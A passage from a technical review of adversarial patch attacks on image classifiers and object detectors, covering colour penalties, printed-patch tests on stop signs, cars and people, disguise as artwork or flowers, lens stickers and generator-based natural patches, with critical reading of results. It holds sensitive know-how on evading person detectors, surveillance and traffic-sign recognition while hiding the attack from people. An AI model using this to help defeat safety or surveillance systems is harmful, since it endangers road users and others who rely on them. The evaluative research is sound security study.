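Yuan and Zhang found only modest gains from using total variation (TV) loss against classifiers, and Bagley and colleagues found almost none in digital tests against a person detector. An attacker who expects the patch to fill much of the picture may have little need for TV loss.

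TV can still leave gradual shifts of colour. Bagley and colleagues limit colour variation further by dividing the patch into clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and giving each cluster its average colour. They recompute the clusters throughout training and pass the gradient through that step, so the clusters' shapes and colours adapt to the attack. Their two main patches had 3,600 and 4,000 clusters.

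They compared these with a patch made by the 2019 recipe, using average precision, which falls as a detector misses more people. With no patch, YOLOv2 scored 100, because its own detections served as the correct answers:

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.2 |
| 2019 recipe | 25.0 |
| 2019 recipe without NPS | 44.6 |
| Clusters added only after training | 30.6 |
| 4,000 clusters during training | 22.2 |
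| 3,600 clusters during training | 16.3 |

The weak result without NPS is odd, since removing a restriction should not weaken an attack tested on image files. It may just reflect variation between training runs. If so, the smaller gaps in the table may be unreliable too.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues placed a screen showing each patch in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. They filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The screen let them swap patches without moving anything, which makes the comparison fair, but the patches in this test were not printed. The clustered patches beat those made with the older method at most distances and angles. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance, with large and erratic exceptions.

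Bagley and colleagues also tested the patches physically on detectors not used in training, but say the results were not good enough to report. The phone app test of the toaster sticker also combined a printed patch with a model not used in training.

### Photographs of patches on a classifier

Yuan and Zhang provide the most relevant recent measurements, because they physically tested a targeted attack on a vision transformer classifier. They printed one patch for each of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They trained each patch on a single view of its object, using random transformations and both penalties, then attached the print and photographed it from many positions, averaging about 305 images per scene.

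The target class ranked first in 45.3% of the photographs. For comparison, they estimated the same rate in two ways without a printer. One warped the flat patch to suit each view and pasted it on, much as digital tests do. The other was AdvScene, their 3D reconstruction method:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
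| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

A digital test can get the average success rate about right and still be badly wrong about the distances and angles at which the patch works. The overall rate for the pasted patch was off by only 6 points. But at close range and steep angles, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of cases, while the real patch almost never worked. At other distances and angles, the pasted patch mostly succeeded less often than the real one.

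The 3D method does better at close and medium range, but beyond 3 metres it overestimates success by 15 to 17 points. The 66.9% at medium range and steep angles is also puzzling when compared with the 0.2% at close range. Different objects may make up most of each group, and with only seven objects, one or two could produce such a gap.

Yuan and Zhang therefore propose replacing the single success rate with an "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch works:

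$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here θ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, Θ is the range tested, and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting the banana test this way would have helped show whether the sticker worked from only one camera position or throughout the room.

They also used rendered scenes to test which random training transformations matter most for classifiers. Patches trained without any transformations had almost no success away from their original view. Training with geometric changes alone worked nearly as well across viewing angles as training with the full set, while blur or camera effects alone left success close to zero. This supports Brown and colleagues' choice to concentrate on geometry, although Yuan and Zhang's geometric changes included perspective, which Brown and colleagues left out in 2017. The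 rendered scenes had no motion blur, print defects or changes in lighting, so training for such effects had little chance to help.

These patches aren't universal, so 45% is only a rough guide to how well a printed toaster sticker would work. A universal patch has a harder task, but its training covers a wider range of positions and backgrounds.

Printing also seems harder on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones. *CAAP* (2026), which attacks systems that identify people by their palmprints, reports lower success for printed patches when the attacker wants one particular identity. Its measure is generous, since it counts an attack as a success if at least one of 20 photographs produces that identity. If each photograph independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the attack would count as a success 64% of the time.

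### A stop sign at close range

D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested printed patches on a stop sign. Their detector, a small version of YOLOv5, ran on a model car, and they had trained the patches against a larger version. They compared three optimised patches with plain white and black squares, and recorded the detector's average confidence over 15 seconds with everything standing still. For the largest patches, averaged over three places on the sign, the confidence changed as follows:

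| Distance | No patch | White square | Black square | Optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, the plain squares produce most of the effect by covering part of the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square beats all three optimised patches, and at 0.90 metres the optimised patches have almost no effect. Tests of printed patches therefore need a plain square of the same size as a control.

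These are drops in a detector's confidence, so they don't give a success rate for targeted attacks on classifiers. But distance reduces a patch's share of the picture in the same way for both. The large patch filled about 14.2% of the picture at 0.30 metres. Its area in the picture shrinks with the square of the distance, so it would fill only about 1.6% at 0.90 metres. Brown and colleagues' digital patches needed roughly 10% of the image for reliable success, and the large patch would fall below that at about 0.36 metres.

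### Cars seen from above

Woo and Lee found that the best place for a patch can differ between digital and physical tests. Digitally, strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5%, and a patch on the roof reduced it by 72.6%. In physical tests on a side street, cars with a roof patch kept 20% to 34% of their normal confidence score, while cars surrounded by strips kept 43% and 75%. The roof patch was less consistent in a car park, where cars kept between 21% and 75% of their normal score.

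Their explanation is that the strips must line up with the car, and small errors in placement or changes of view disrupt that alignment, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The toaster sticker also sits beside the object, but it was trained at random positions, so misalignment should affect it less. Digital tests of classifier patches may still rank two designs in the wrong order.

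It is also unclear whether simulating weather during training helps. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't, because patches trained with artificial rain, fog and snow reduced the detector's confidence less. But those patches lowered its mean average precision more in all three placements they tested.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from printing. In its tests, the patches kept consistently high success rates against detectors, both in photographs of printed pictures and as printed patches in real scenes.

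Shrestha and colleagues' physical test had the opposite result. They printed the decal made with measured inks, put it on two toy vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. In 21 pairs the scaled-down camera height fell within the simulated range, and the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. With no successes in 21 trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 13.3\%$$

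The test can't show that printing weakened the decal. The success rate in simulation was only 12.1%, and at that rate 21 independent trials would have about a 7% chance of producing no successes. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials would be. The decal did hide a vehicle in one of three other pairs, which were excluded because the camera was closer than in any of the simulations.

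## Disguising a patch as a chosen picture

Anyone who notices a printed patch and finds it odd can take it down. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, call the pattern of the 2017 patch obtrusive. Brown and colleagues had already tried to make patches less obtrusive by training them to look like a picture of the attacker's choice. They variously describe the aim as making the patch less noticeable to people, passing it off as an "innocuous sticker", or making it look like art. A patch can meet one of these aims and fail another.

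### Four meanings of camouflage

"Camouflage" can mean any of the following:

- People cannot see the patch.
- People can see it, but it does not draw the eye.
- People look at it and see something harmless.
- People see something strange but do not realise it is an attack.

An invisible patch would meet all four aims, and a patch that looks harmless also meets the last. But a patch can meet the last aim without being invisible or looking harmless. Most people would have no idea what the plain toaster sticker is for, yet it is easy to notice.

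Take a tie-dye sticker with a peace sign on it, and put it first on a laptop and then on a stop sign. Nobody has tested this with observers, so the answers here are only judgements:

| Aim | On a laptop | On a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot see it | No | No |
| It does not draw the eye | Probably, among other stickers | Probably not, on a plain red sign |
| It looks harmless | Yes | The picture does, but it is out of place |
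| Nobody realises it is an attack | Probably | Probably, but someone may remove it as vandalism |

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and shaped them like graffiti, which suits the location. They expect most people to ignore graffiti, so the attack would "hide in the human psyche". This is the fourth aim, since nobody would mistake the stickers for part of the sign.

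How much camouflage an attacker needs depends on who is watching. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input, and found no compelling example. A less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. In the workshop version of their paper, Brown and colleagues imagine a patch that is obvious to people but might still fool an airport surveillance system. They add that an attacker can make a patch less noticeable without changing its design by placing it somewhere inconspicuous in the background.

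### A limit on each pixel and a penalty on the total

Brown and colleagues state the disguise as a constraint on the patch:

$$\|p - p_{orig}\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $p_{orig}$ is the starting picture. This is the limit from the standard faint attack, applied to the patch instead of the whole photograph.

The experiment they report used a different method. They minimised the L2 distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and applied a peace-sign mask during training. The loss in Brown and colleagues' notebook has a matching term:

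$$-\log P(\hat{y}) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The first part is the usual attack loss, averaged over the batch. In the second part, *q* is the disguise picture and α sets how much the patch's likeness to it counts. The default α is zero, which means no disguise. The notebook includes no disguised run and Brown and colleagues give no value for α, so it is unclear how closely their patch had to match the tie-dye.

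A limit applies to every pixel, while a penalty applies only to the total. Suppose a patch has four grey pixels, and the target's score rises by 0.10 for each level that pixel A moves and by 0.01 for each level that B, C or D moves. One attacker has a limit of 20 levels. Another has a penalty, with α set so that the total L2 distance comes out the same:

| | Limit of 20 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A | 20 | 39.4 |
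| Change in each of B, C and D | 20 | 3.9 |
| L2 distance | 40 | 40 |
| Rise in target's score | 2.6 | 4.1 |

With the limit, the attacker can change any pixel by up to 20 levels without penalty, so every pixel changes by the full 20. With the penalty, each further level adds more to the penalty than the last, so the attacker stops changing a pixel when the penalty for one more level equals the gain. This happens at a change of *g*/α, where *g* is the gain per level. Pixel A has ten times the gain of the others, so it changes ten times as much and ends up well outside the 20-level limit.

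In a full-sized patch, the penalty can allow a visible mark because it depends only on the sum of squared changes. The notebook's patch has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values on a scale from −1 to 1. If every value changes by 0.1, or about 13 levels out of 255, half the sum of squares is about 1,341. Turning about 224 pixels from black to white, enough for a solid square 15 pixels wide, gives the same total. A limit of 0.1 on the change to each value would rule out that square, but the penalty treats it the same as a faint change spread over the whole patch. α also has to be small, because the attack losses printed in the notebook are mostly between 1 and 16. With a total of 1,341, even an α of 0.01 would let the penalty dominate.

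Neither distance measures how different two pictures look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by any of these measures. People who see the sticker have never seen the original tie-dye, so they can't tell that a swirl has moved. Tie-dye is also irregular, which probably makes changes to it harder to notice.

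Duan and colleagues therefore replace pixel distance with a distance between styles:

$$D_s = \sum_{l} \big\|G(F_l(x^s)) - G(F_l(x'))\big\|_2^2$$

$F_l$ gives the features that layer *l* extracts from an image, $x^s$ is a picture in the desired style, and $x'$ is the altered image. *G* records which features tend to occur together but not where, so the attacker can rearrange a texture freely as long as it remains the same kind of texture. The researchers used this distance to make changes that look like stains on a stop sign, and a patch that looks like a product label.

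### The peace sign

The notebook can either paint the peace sign in black over the patch or cut the patch to the shape of the sign, so that the scene shows through the gaps. Brown and colleagues don't specify which method they used for the paper. Both methods use up part of the patch's area, but applying the mask during training lets the remaining pixels partly compensate.

The public code for the painted version has a bug. For the three networks that take images 224 pixels wide, the code resizes the unpainted patch, so those networks never receive the peace sign during training. The notebook still displays and saves the patch with the sign on it. It is unclear whether the bug affected the published experiment.

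### What the disguise costs

Brown and colleagues conclude that a disguised patch can "retain much of its power", but they again report their results only as curves. Karmon and colleagues read those results as showing that a plain patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed 90% of the time, and a disguised patch about 35%.

The disguised patch therefore needs 3.5 times the area, or nearly twice the width. A round sticker 10 cm wide covers 10% of a square picture that shows 28 cm of the table. For the sticker to cover 35%, the camera has to move in until the picture shows only 15 cm, which is too little to fit an ordinary banana. A patch of that size at a random position may also succeed partly because it hides much of the photograph. "Much of its power" is fair if the patch can be that large, but generous for a small sticker on a table.

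It makes sense that a disguise has a cost. Let *J*(*p*) be the average log-probability of the target for patch *p*. An attacker without a disguise can choose from all patches, and an attacker with a limit can choose only from those close to the starting picture. All of the second attacker's options are also open to the first, so

$$\max_{\|p-p_{orig}\|_\infty<\varepsilon} J(p) \;\le\; \max_p J(p)$$

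The two sides are equal only if patches within the limit can match the strongest possible patch or come arbitrarily close to it in strength.

A similar argument applies to the penalty. Let *D* be half the squared distance to the disguise picture. Suppose patch 1 is the best for a weight α₁ and patch 2 is the best for a larger weight α₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

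$$J_1 - \alpha_1 D_1 \ge J_2 - \alpha_1 D_2, \qquad J_2 - \alpha_2 D_2 \ge J_1 - \alpha_2 D_1$$

Adding these gives (α₂ − α₁)(*D*₁ − *D*₂) ≥ 0, so patch 2 is at least as close to the disguise. The first inequality then gives *J*₁ ≥ *J*₂. A heavier weight can therefore improve the likeness but can never strengthen the best attack. Later work on detectors reports the same trade-off. In *MVPatch* (2023), raising the weight on naturalness from 1 to 3 lifted a naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01 and weakened the attack. *CNCA* (2024), which studies camouflage for vehicles, attributes the weaker attack to the smaller range of patterns left to search.

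These inequalities compare the best possible patches, and training may not find them. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, trained patches that hide people from detectors, with a penalty that pulls each patch towards a chosen artwork. They compared these with undisguised patches made by the 2019 recipe from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

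| Detector | Undisguised | Disguised as artwork |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 | 34.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9 | 17.7 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.3 | 8.8 |

The undisguised patch was stronger on four of the five detectors but weaker on YOLOv3. The YOLOv3 result must come from the search or from other differences between the two methods, such as the older one's penalty on unprintable colours.

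The choice of distance measure and picture also affects how well the patch works. Using mean squared error, which is much like the 2017 penalty, Guesmi and colleagues reduced YOLOv4-tiny's precision to 14. Using cosine similarity, which ignores overall brightness, they reduced it to 8.8, and the patch also looked more like the artwork, scoring 0.95 rather than 0.88 on a standard measure of structural similarity. Patches based on four other artworks reduced precision to between 9.9 and 15.1. An attacker who doesn't care which picture the patch resembles can try several and keep the one that lowers precision most.

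### A flower that looks like a stop sign

The easiest disguise may be a picture that already resembles the target, though the resemblance makes it less of a disguise. The attack in *Dynamic Deception* makes a detector report a stop sign, and it uses a weighted L2 penalty like the one from 2017. A mountain scene worked poorly as the disguise, so the researchers switched to a red camellia, which is closer to a stop sign in colour and shape. The patched flower succeeded on 32.57% of test images against the detector used in training, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower.

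That gap mostly disappeared in a driving simulator, where a different model controlled the car. Two simulated pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked alongside the car. The car came to a full stop in five of ten runs with the patched flower, three of ten with the plain flower and one of ten with ordinary shirts. These are too few runs to tell whether the patch had any effect beyond that of the plain flower. The flower's resemblance to a stop sign may explain much of the result, and someone wearing an ordinary camellia print could cause the same error by accident.

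### Large and faint, or small and solid

A disguised patch is less striking than an undisguised one of the same size, but it has to be larger to work as well. On Karmon and colleagues' reading, an attacker would have to replace an undisguised sticker 10 cm wide with a tie-dye one nearly 19 cm wide to keep the same success rate from the same distance. The larger sticker could cover more than half the width of a laptop lid. Brown and colleagues tested no human observers, so it is not known which sticker people would notice first.

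They also report no printed test of the disguised version. Printing could well weaken it more than it weakens the plain patch, because a small ε allows only faint changes to the tie-dye picture. If ε were 20, the average printing and scanning error that Sharif and colleagues measured would exceed the maximum allowed change.

Making the patch partly transparent is another way to trade size against visibility. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) trained a mask together with the patch. Each mask value sets the patch's opacity at that point, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). They added a penalty on the square of the average mask value, which they call obtrusiveness. The average equals the patch's area multiplied by its opacity, so a patch covering 25% of the picture at 40% opacity counts the same as a solid one covering 10%.

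In digital tests on ResNet-50, the larger, fainter patches generally succeeded more often than solid patches with the same obtrusiveness score. But Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked the score to human perception, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a faint stain across a quarter of a picture more or less than a small solid sticker.

### A sticker on the camera lens

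An attacker can also leave the scene alone and change the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter printed small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the lens. The lens can't focus on something so close, so each solid dot becomes a large, blurry, see-through spot in the picture. They model a spot as a blend of the scene *x* and the dot's colour γ:

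$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\gamma, \qquad a = a_{max}\, e^{-d^{\beta}}$$

Here *d* is the squared distance from the centre of the spot, divided by the square of its radius, and β controls how sharply the spot fades. In one of their illustrations, $a_{max}$ is 0.3 and β is 1. If the scene has a value of 200 and the spot a value of 40, the blended value is 152 at the centre and about 182 one radius away.

The attacker cannot produce fine patterns through the lens, and below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes its spot fainter instead of smaller. The researchers therefore photographed 50 real dots, fitted the model to them, and fixed the radius, opacity and fade at the values they found. They then optimised only the position and colour of each of six dots, choosing from 2,025 grid positions and ten colours. Each spot has a radius of about 40 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, so together the spots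 can cover up to 60% of the picture, though only faintly.

They made each sticker for one kind of object and one target, then filmed the object from various angles and distances. ResNet-50 classified 1,000 frames per sticker:

| Object | Target | Target ranks first | Correct label ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
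| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

The average targeted rate is about 52%, but frames from one video of one object are far from independent. Simulated stickers did worse on varied ImageNet photographs, averaging 31% over 50 pairs of classes. The stickers are universal only over photographs of one class, so they are closer to Benz and colleagues' coffee-mug patches than to the toaster sticker.

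Keeping the spots faint and printable also lowers the success rate here. When the researchers let the dots take any colour, size and opacity, a digital attack turned street signs into "projector" 83% of the time. Realistic dots averaged 33% for street signs over 50 random targets. "Projector" may be an easy target, but the unrestricted attack also relied on opaque, bright spots that nobody could print on film. Adding more dots raises the success rate. For keyboard to mouse, it rose in simulation from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten, but the researchers stopped at six on the printed stickers to keep them inconspicuous. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) later extended the idea to object detectors, with a sticker designed to suppress one class while leaving the others detectable.

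A lens sticker meets different aims among the four depending on where the observer is. People looking at the keyboard see nothing unusual, so the attack is invisible in the scene. The spots are always visible in the video, so the sticker fails the first aim there. The researchers think viewers would be unlikely to notice the spots (the second aim) or would dismiss them as dust on the camera (the third). This is plausible for someone glancing at a screen, but the researchers didn't test it with viewers. Someone who inspects the lens will find a piece of film with coloured dots, which is harder to explain as dust.

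## Natural-looking patches and whether people notice them

Brown and colleagues disguised their patch by starting from a tie-dye picture and changing its pixels. Later attackers used an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. They searched for the list whose picture best fooled the classifier. If the generator produces only flowers, every candidate patch should look more or less like a flower.

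### Searching a generator's inputs

Many of these attacks use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator *G* takes a list of random numbers *z*, the latent vector, and outputs a picture. The discriminator *D* takes real and generated pictures and gives each a score for realism. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real pictures above generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its own pictures. One common version, leaving out a term that stops the scores from changing too steeply, is

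$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

where *x* is a real picture. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks on classifiers.)

The attacker then keeps the generator's weights fixed and feeds its pictures to the classifier as patches. The gradient of the attack loss passes back through the classifier and the generator to the latent vector, which is all the attacker changes. A colour patch of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and a pixel attack can change each one separately. The latent vector might have only 128 numbers, each of which affects the whole picture, so the attacker can change a flower's shape or colour but can't easily add specks of noise.

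Using a generator doesn't guarantee a natural picture, though. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) searched two GANs for patches against the detector YOLOv3. The generated flowers grew darker as training went on, and one patch turned completely black, probably because the search had reached latent vectors unlike those used to train the generator. Randomly varying the patch's brightness, contrast and noise during training largely fixed the problem.

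### Flowers as universal patches

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2021), Doan, Xue and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers. They chose flowers because a flower suits many scenes and could appear on a T-shirt, a hat or a sticker. They trained a GAN with a latent vector of 128 numbers on 945 flower photographs they had collected from the web.

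Their program cuts away the background around each generated flower and pastes the flower into the bottom right corner of a photograph. It then looks for the latent vector that solves

$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log P(\hat{y} \mid x') + \lambda \log P(y \mid x')\big], \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot G(z)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the target class, *y* is the photograph's correct class and *m* is the flower-shaped mask. Lowering this loss makes the target more probable and the correct class less so. Each step moves every number in *z* by 0.01. Once a flower fools enough of a batch of photographs, the program checks it on a validation set. If it fails there, the program tries a new random vector.

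Doan and colleagues set the number of steps to 20. If that means 20 steps from each starting point, the latent vector can move at most 0.2 × √128, or about 2.3, while two random latent vectors are typically about 16 apart. The program therefore probably finds good flowers mainly by trying many starting points and using the gradient to improve each one only slightly.

They searched with 100 ImageNet images and then tested the flowers on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set:

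| Target class | Network | Success on 100 images | Success on 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96% | 94.1% |
| Artichoke | Inception v3 | 94% | 94.5% |
| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96% | 94.2% |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97% | 95.1% |

The paper claims success rates of over 95%, but only the conch flower reaches that on the full set. The rates fell by less than two percentage points between 100 images and 50,000, so these patches are universal.

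The targets may have been easy for a flower to imitate. Doan and colleagues say they picked them at random, but an artichoke is a flower bud, and custard apples and pineapples are covered in petal-like segments. A toaster would probably have been harder. As a control, the researchers pasted 256 ordinary flowers onto 1,000 images, covering about 20% of each, and the share of wrong labels rose only from 21.1% to 30.5%. This shows that not just any flower would work, but it doesn't test whether flowers suit these particular targets.

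Doan and colleagues tested the conch flower in nine positions, eight around the border and one in the centre. Its success rate on the 50,000 images ranged from 91.8% to 96.5%, although the search had used only the bottom right corner. The rate was higher than in that corner at only three of the other eight positions, and it was slightly lower in the centre. These results fit poorly with Doan and colleagues' explanation that moving the flower raises its success by hiding the main object, since hiding the object should help most in the centre.

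These flowers cover 10% to 20% of the image. On VGG-16, they did about as well as the plain 2017 patch at the same size and far better than the tie-dye version, which had to cover about 35% of the image to work reliably. Some of that improvement may come from the target class, because Brown and colleagues' patches were made to produce "toaster", while the VGG-16 flower in the table produces "custard apple".

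The flowers transfer less well than the paper suggests. Doan and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar networks only as untargeted attacks. The best, made on WideResNet50, caused errors on 63% to 78% of 100 images. One made on SqueezeNet caused errors on 36% to 51%, not far above the networks' ordinary error rates of roughly 20% to 30%. These results fit a 2025 statement by Kazoom and colleagues that no existing method combined a chosen target, a realistic look and black-box use.

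For the physical test, Doan and colleagues printed the flowers at 300 dots per inch without adjusting the colours for the printer, then filmed them with an iPhone 6S. They report that the classifier output the target in more than 90% of frames, for everyday objects such as a coffee mug and for faces that a network labelled "Barack Obama". They filmed in varied places and lighting but don't break the figure down by distance or angle. Yuan and Zhang's photographs showed that a single average can hide views from which a patch never works.

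### Patches disguised from the network

Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau and colleagues had a different reason for wanting natural-looking patches. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, they look for recognisable features that make a network err, so that people can learn what the network responds to. They searched BigGAN, a generator that produces pictures of many kinds of object, by changing numbers partway through its calculation as well as its inputs. Their loss is

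$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(\delta,x,t,l))\big] + \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 R + \lambda_3 H - \lambda_4 X$$

Here δ is the change made inside the generator, *A* pastes the resulting patch onto an image, and *TV* is the total variation penalty on fine detail. The other three terms form the disguise, and each depends on the patch alone, enlarged to the size of a full picture:

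- *R* is high when the discriminator finds the patch unrealistic.
- *H* is the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when the classifier is unsure what the patch shows. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.39, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10.
- *X* is the classifier's loss for the target class. The minus sign rewards patches that don't look like the target.

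Together these terms favour a patch that looks realistic and clearly shows something other than the target. The attacker doesn't choose what it shows.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared seven methods: the full method, five versions with parts removed, and the pixel method from 2017. With each, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that ResNet-50 did not label as the target when given the patch alone. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the image. The pixel method produced the lowest target confidence of the seven. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, gave an average target confidence of 0.0024.

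A pixel attack can in principle produce any patch the generator can, so the pixel search must have missed stronger patches. The generator may help by steering the search towards large, coherent shapes. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the 2017 method by discarding patches that looked like their target to the network.

For the physical test, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made 100 more patches, printed the ten with the highest target confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses. Confidence in the target class averaged 0.312 over the 90 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.318. They note that printing reduced the patches' effect by less than half.

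The average confidence doesn't show how often the target class ranked first. A target with a confidence of 0.3 can rank first if the rest is spread over many classes, while one with 0.45 can rank below banana at 0.5. The large standard deviation also means that some photographs worked far better than others. Since these were the best ten of 100, a typical patch from this method would presumably do worse.

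Casper, Nadeau and colleagues call a patch "disguised" based on how the network classifies it, and they state that fooling people is not the main goal. One of their patches targets "pufferfish" but clearly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when it fills the picture. The crane has some of a pufferfish's pattern and colouring, though, and the researchers suggest that shrinking the patch for the attack may blur the crane and make the pufferfish features more prominent. A person looking at the sticker from across the room might also see less of the crane.

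They compared how realistic the patches looked by measuring the confidence of another network, Inception v3, in whatever class each patch seemed to show. They used no human raters.

### Does a natural look cost strength?

*The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper about attacks on traffic signs, describes the trade-off between a patch's strength and its stealth as inherent. This must be true in one sense, since the strongest disguised patch can't be stronger than the strongest patch of any kind. It is more useful to know how much strength an attacker loses in practice by disguising a patch.

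To measure how much the need to look like flowers weakened their patches, Doan and colleagues removed that restriction and let training change the generator's weights as well. On VGG-16, the new patches succeeded nearly 100% of the time at about 5% of the image, while the flowers needed more than 10%. On Inception v3, new patches covering 2% of the image averaged 98.1% success over Karmon and colleagues' 14 target classes, compared with 74.1% for Karmon's own patches. With this generator, a patch that looks like a flower therefore needs at least twice the area to work as well.

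For detectors, the evidence is mixed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues placed one universal patch at a fixed position in street scenes and measured how well YOLOv3 still found people:

| Patch | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3 |
| Plain black square | 55.2 |
| Pixel attack | 28.4 |
| Patches from an already trained GAN | 32.0 to 41.8 |
| GAN trained together with the patch | 46.0 |

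The pixel attack was the strongest, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues call the trade-off evident. But they also judged the BigGAN patches the most natural, and one of those achieved the 32.0, so among the generated patches, the more natural ones were not always weaker against people. The test set had only 45 images, so small differences mean little.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of the trade-off in *Diff-NAT*, which again concerns detectors. They sort earlier methods for hiding people into three groups, according to whether the attacker fixes a style, a reference picture or the subject that a generator draws. They think the patches are weak because all three kinds of method search only a small part of the range of natural pictures.

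Yan and colleagues use a diffusion model to let the subject change during the search. The model starts from random noise, which takes the place of the latent vector, and removes a little of the noise at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. They begin with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and alternate between adjusting the starting noise and adjusting the numbers that represent the word "dog". The picture can gradually turn from a dog into another animal or object if that makes the attack stronger.

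They tested the parts separately on YOLOv3, where a lower average precision means a stronger attack:

| What the attacker adjusts | Fixed or starting subject | Picture width | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Dog | 256 pixels | 56.5 |
| Subject only | Dog | 256 pixels | 33.0 |
| Both | Dog | 256 pixels | 22.9 |
| Noise only | Dog | 512 pixels | 24.2 |
| Noise only | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 pixels | 25.4 |
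| Noise only | Cat on a windowsill | 512 pixels | 53.9 |
| Noise only | Sunflower field | 512 pixels | 60.1 |

A dog makes a far stronger patch than a field of sunflowers, so an attacker who will accept any natural picture loses less strength than one who insists on a particular subject. But doubling the picture's width, with the subject fixed, strengthened the patch almost as much as the whole method did. Some of the weakness that Yan and colleagues attribute to a fixed subject may instead come from running the diffusion model at an unsuitable size.

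The main results compare Diff-NAT only with other natural-looking patches, so they don't show how much weaker it is than an undisguised patch. Figures from separate papers suggest the difference may be small. Diff-NAT reduced average precision to 4.4 on YOLOv2, 22.9 on YOLOv3 and 13.7 on YOLOv4. Guesmi and colleagues reported 2.1, 22.5 and 12.9 for the undisguised 2019 patch. The test conditions may differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

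Attackers can also remove some of a patch's conspicuous features with little loss of effectiveness. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, found that patches are far brighter than they need to be and still work after colour changes and added noise. The bright colours of a typical patch seem to be partly a by-product of unrestricted training.

The trade-off seems real but smaller than it appeared in the tie-dye experiment. It is largest for an attacker who needs a small patch or a particular subject.

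### Asking people

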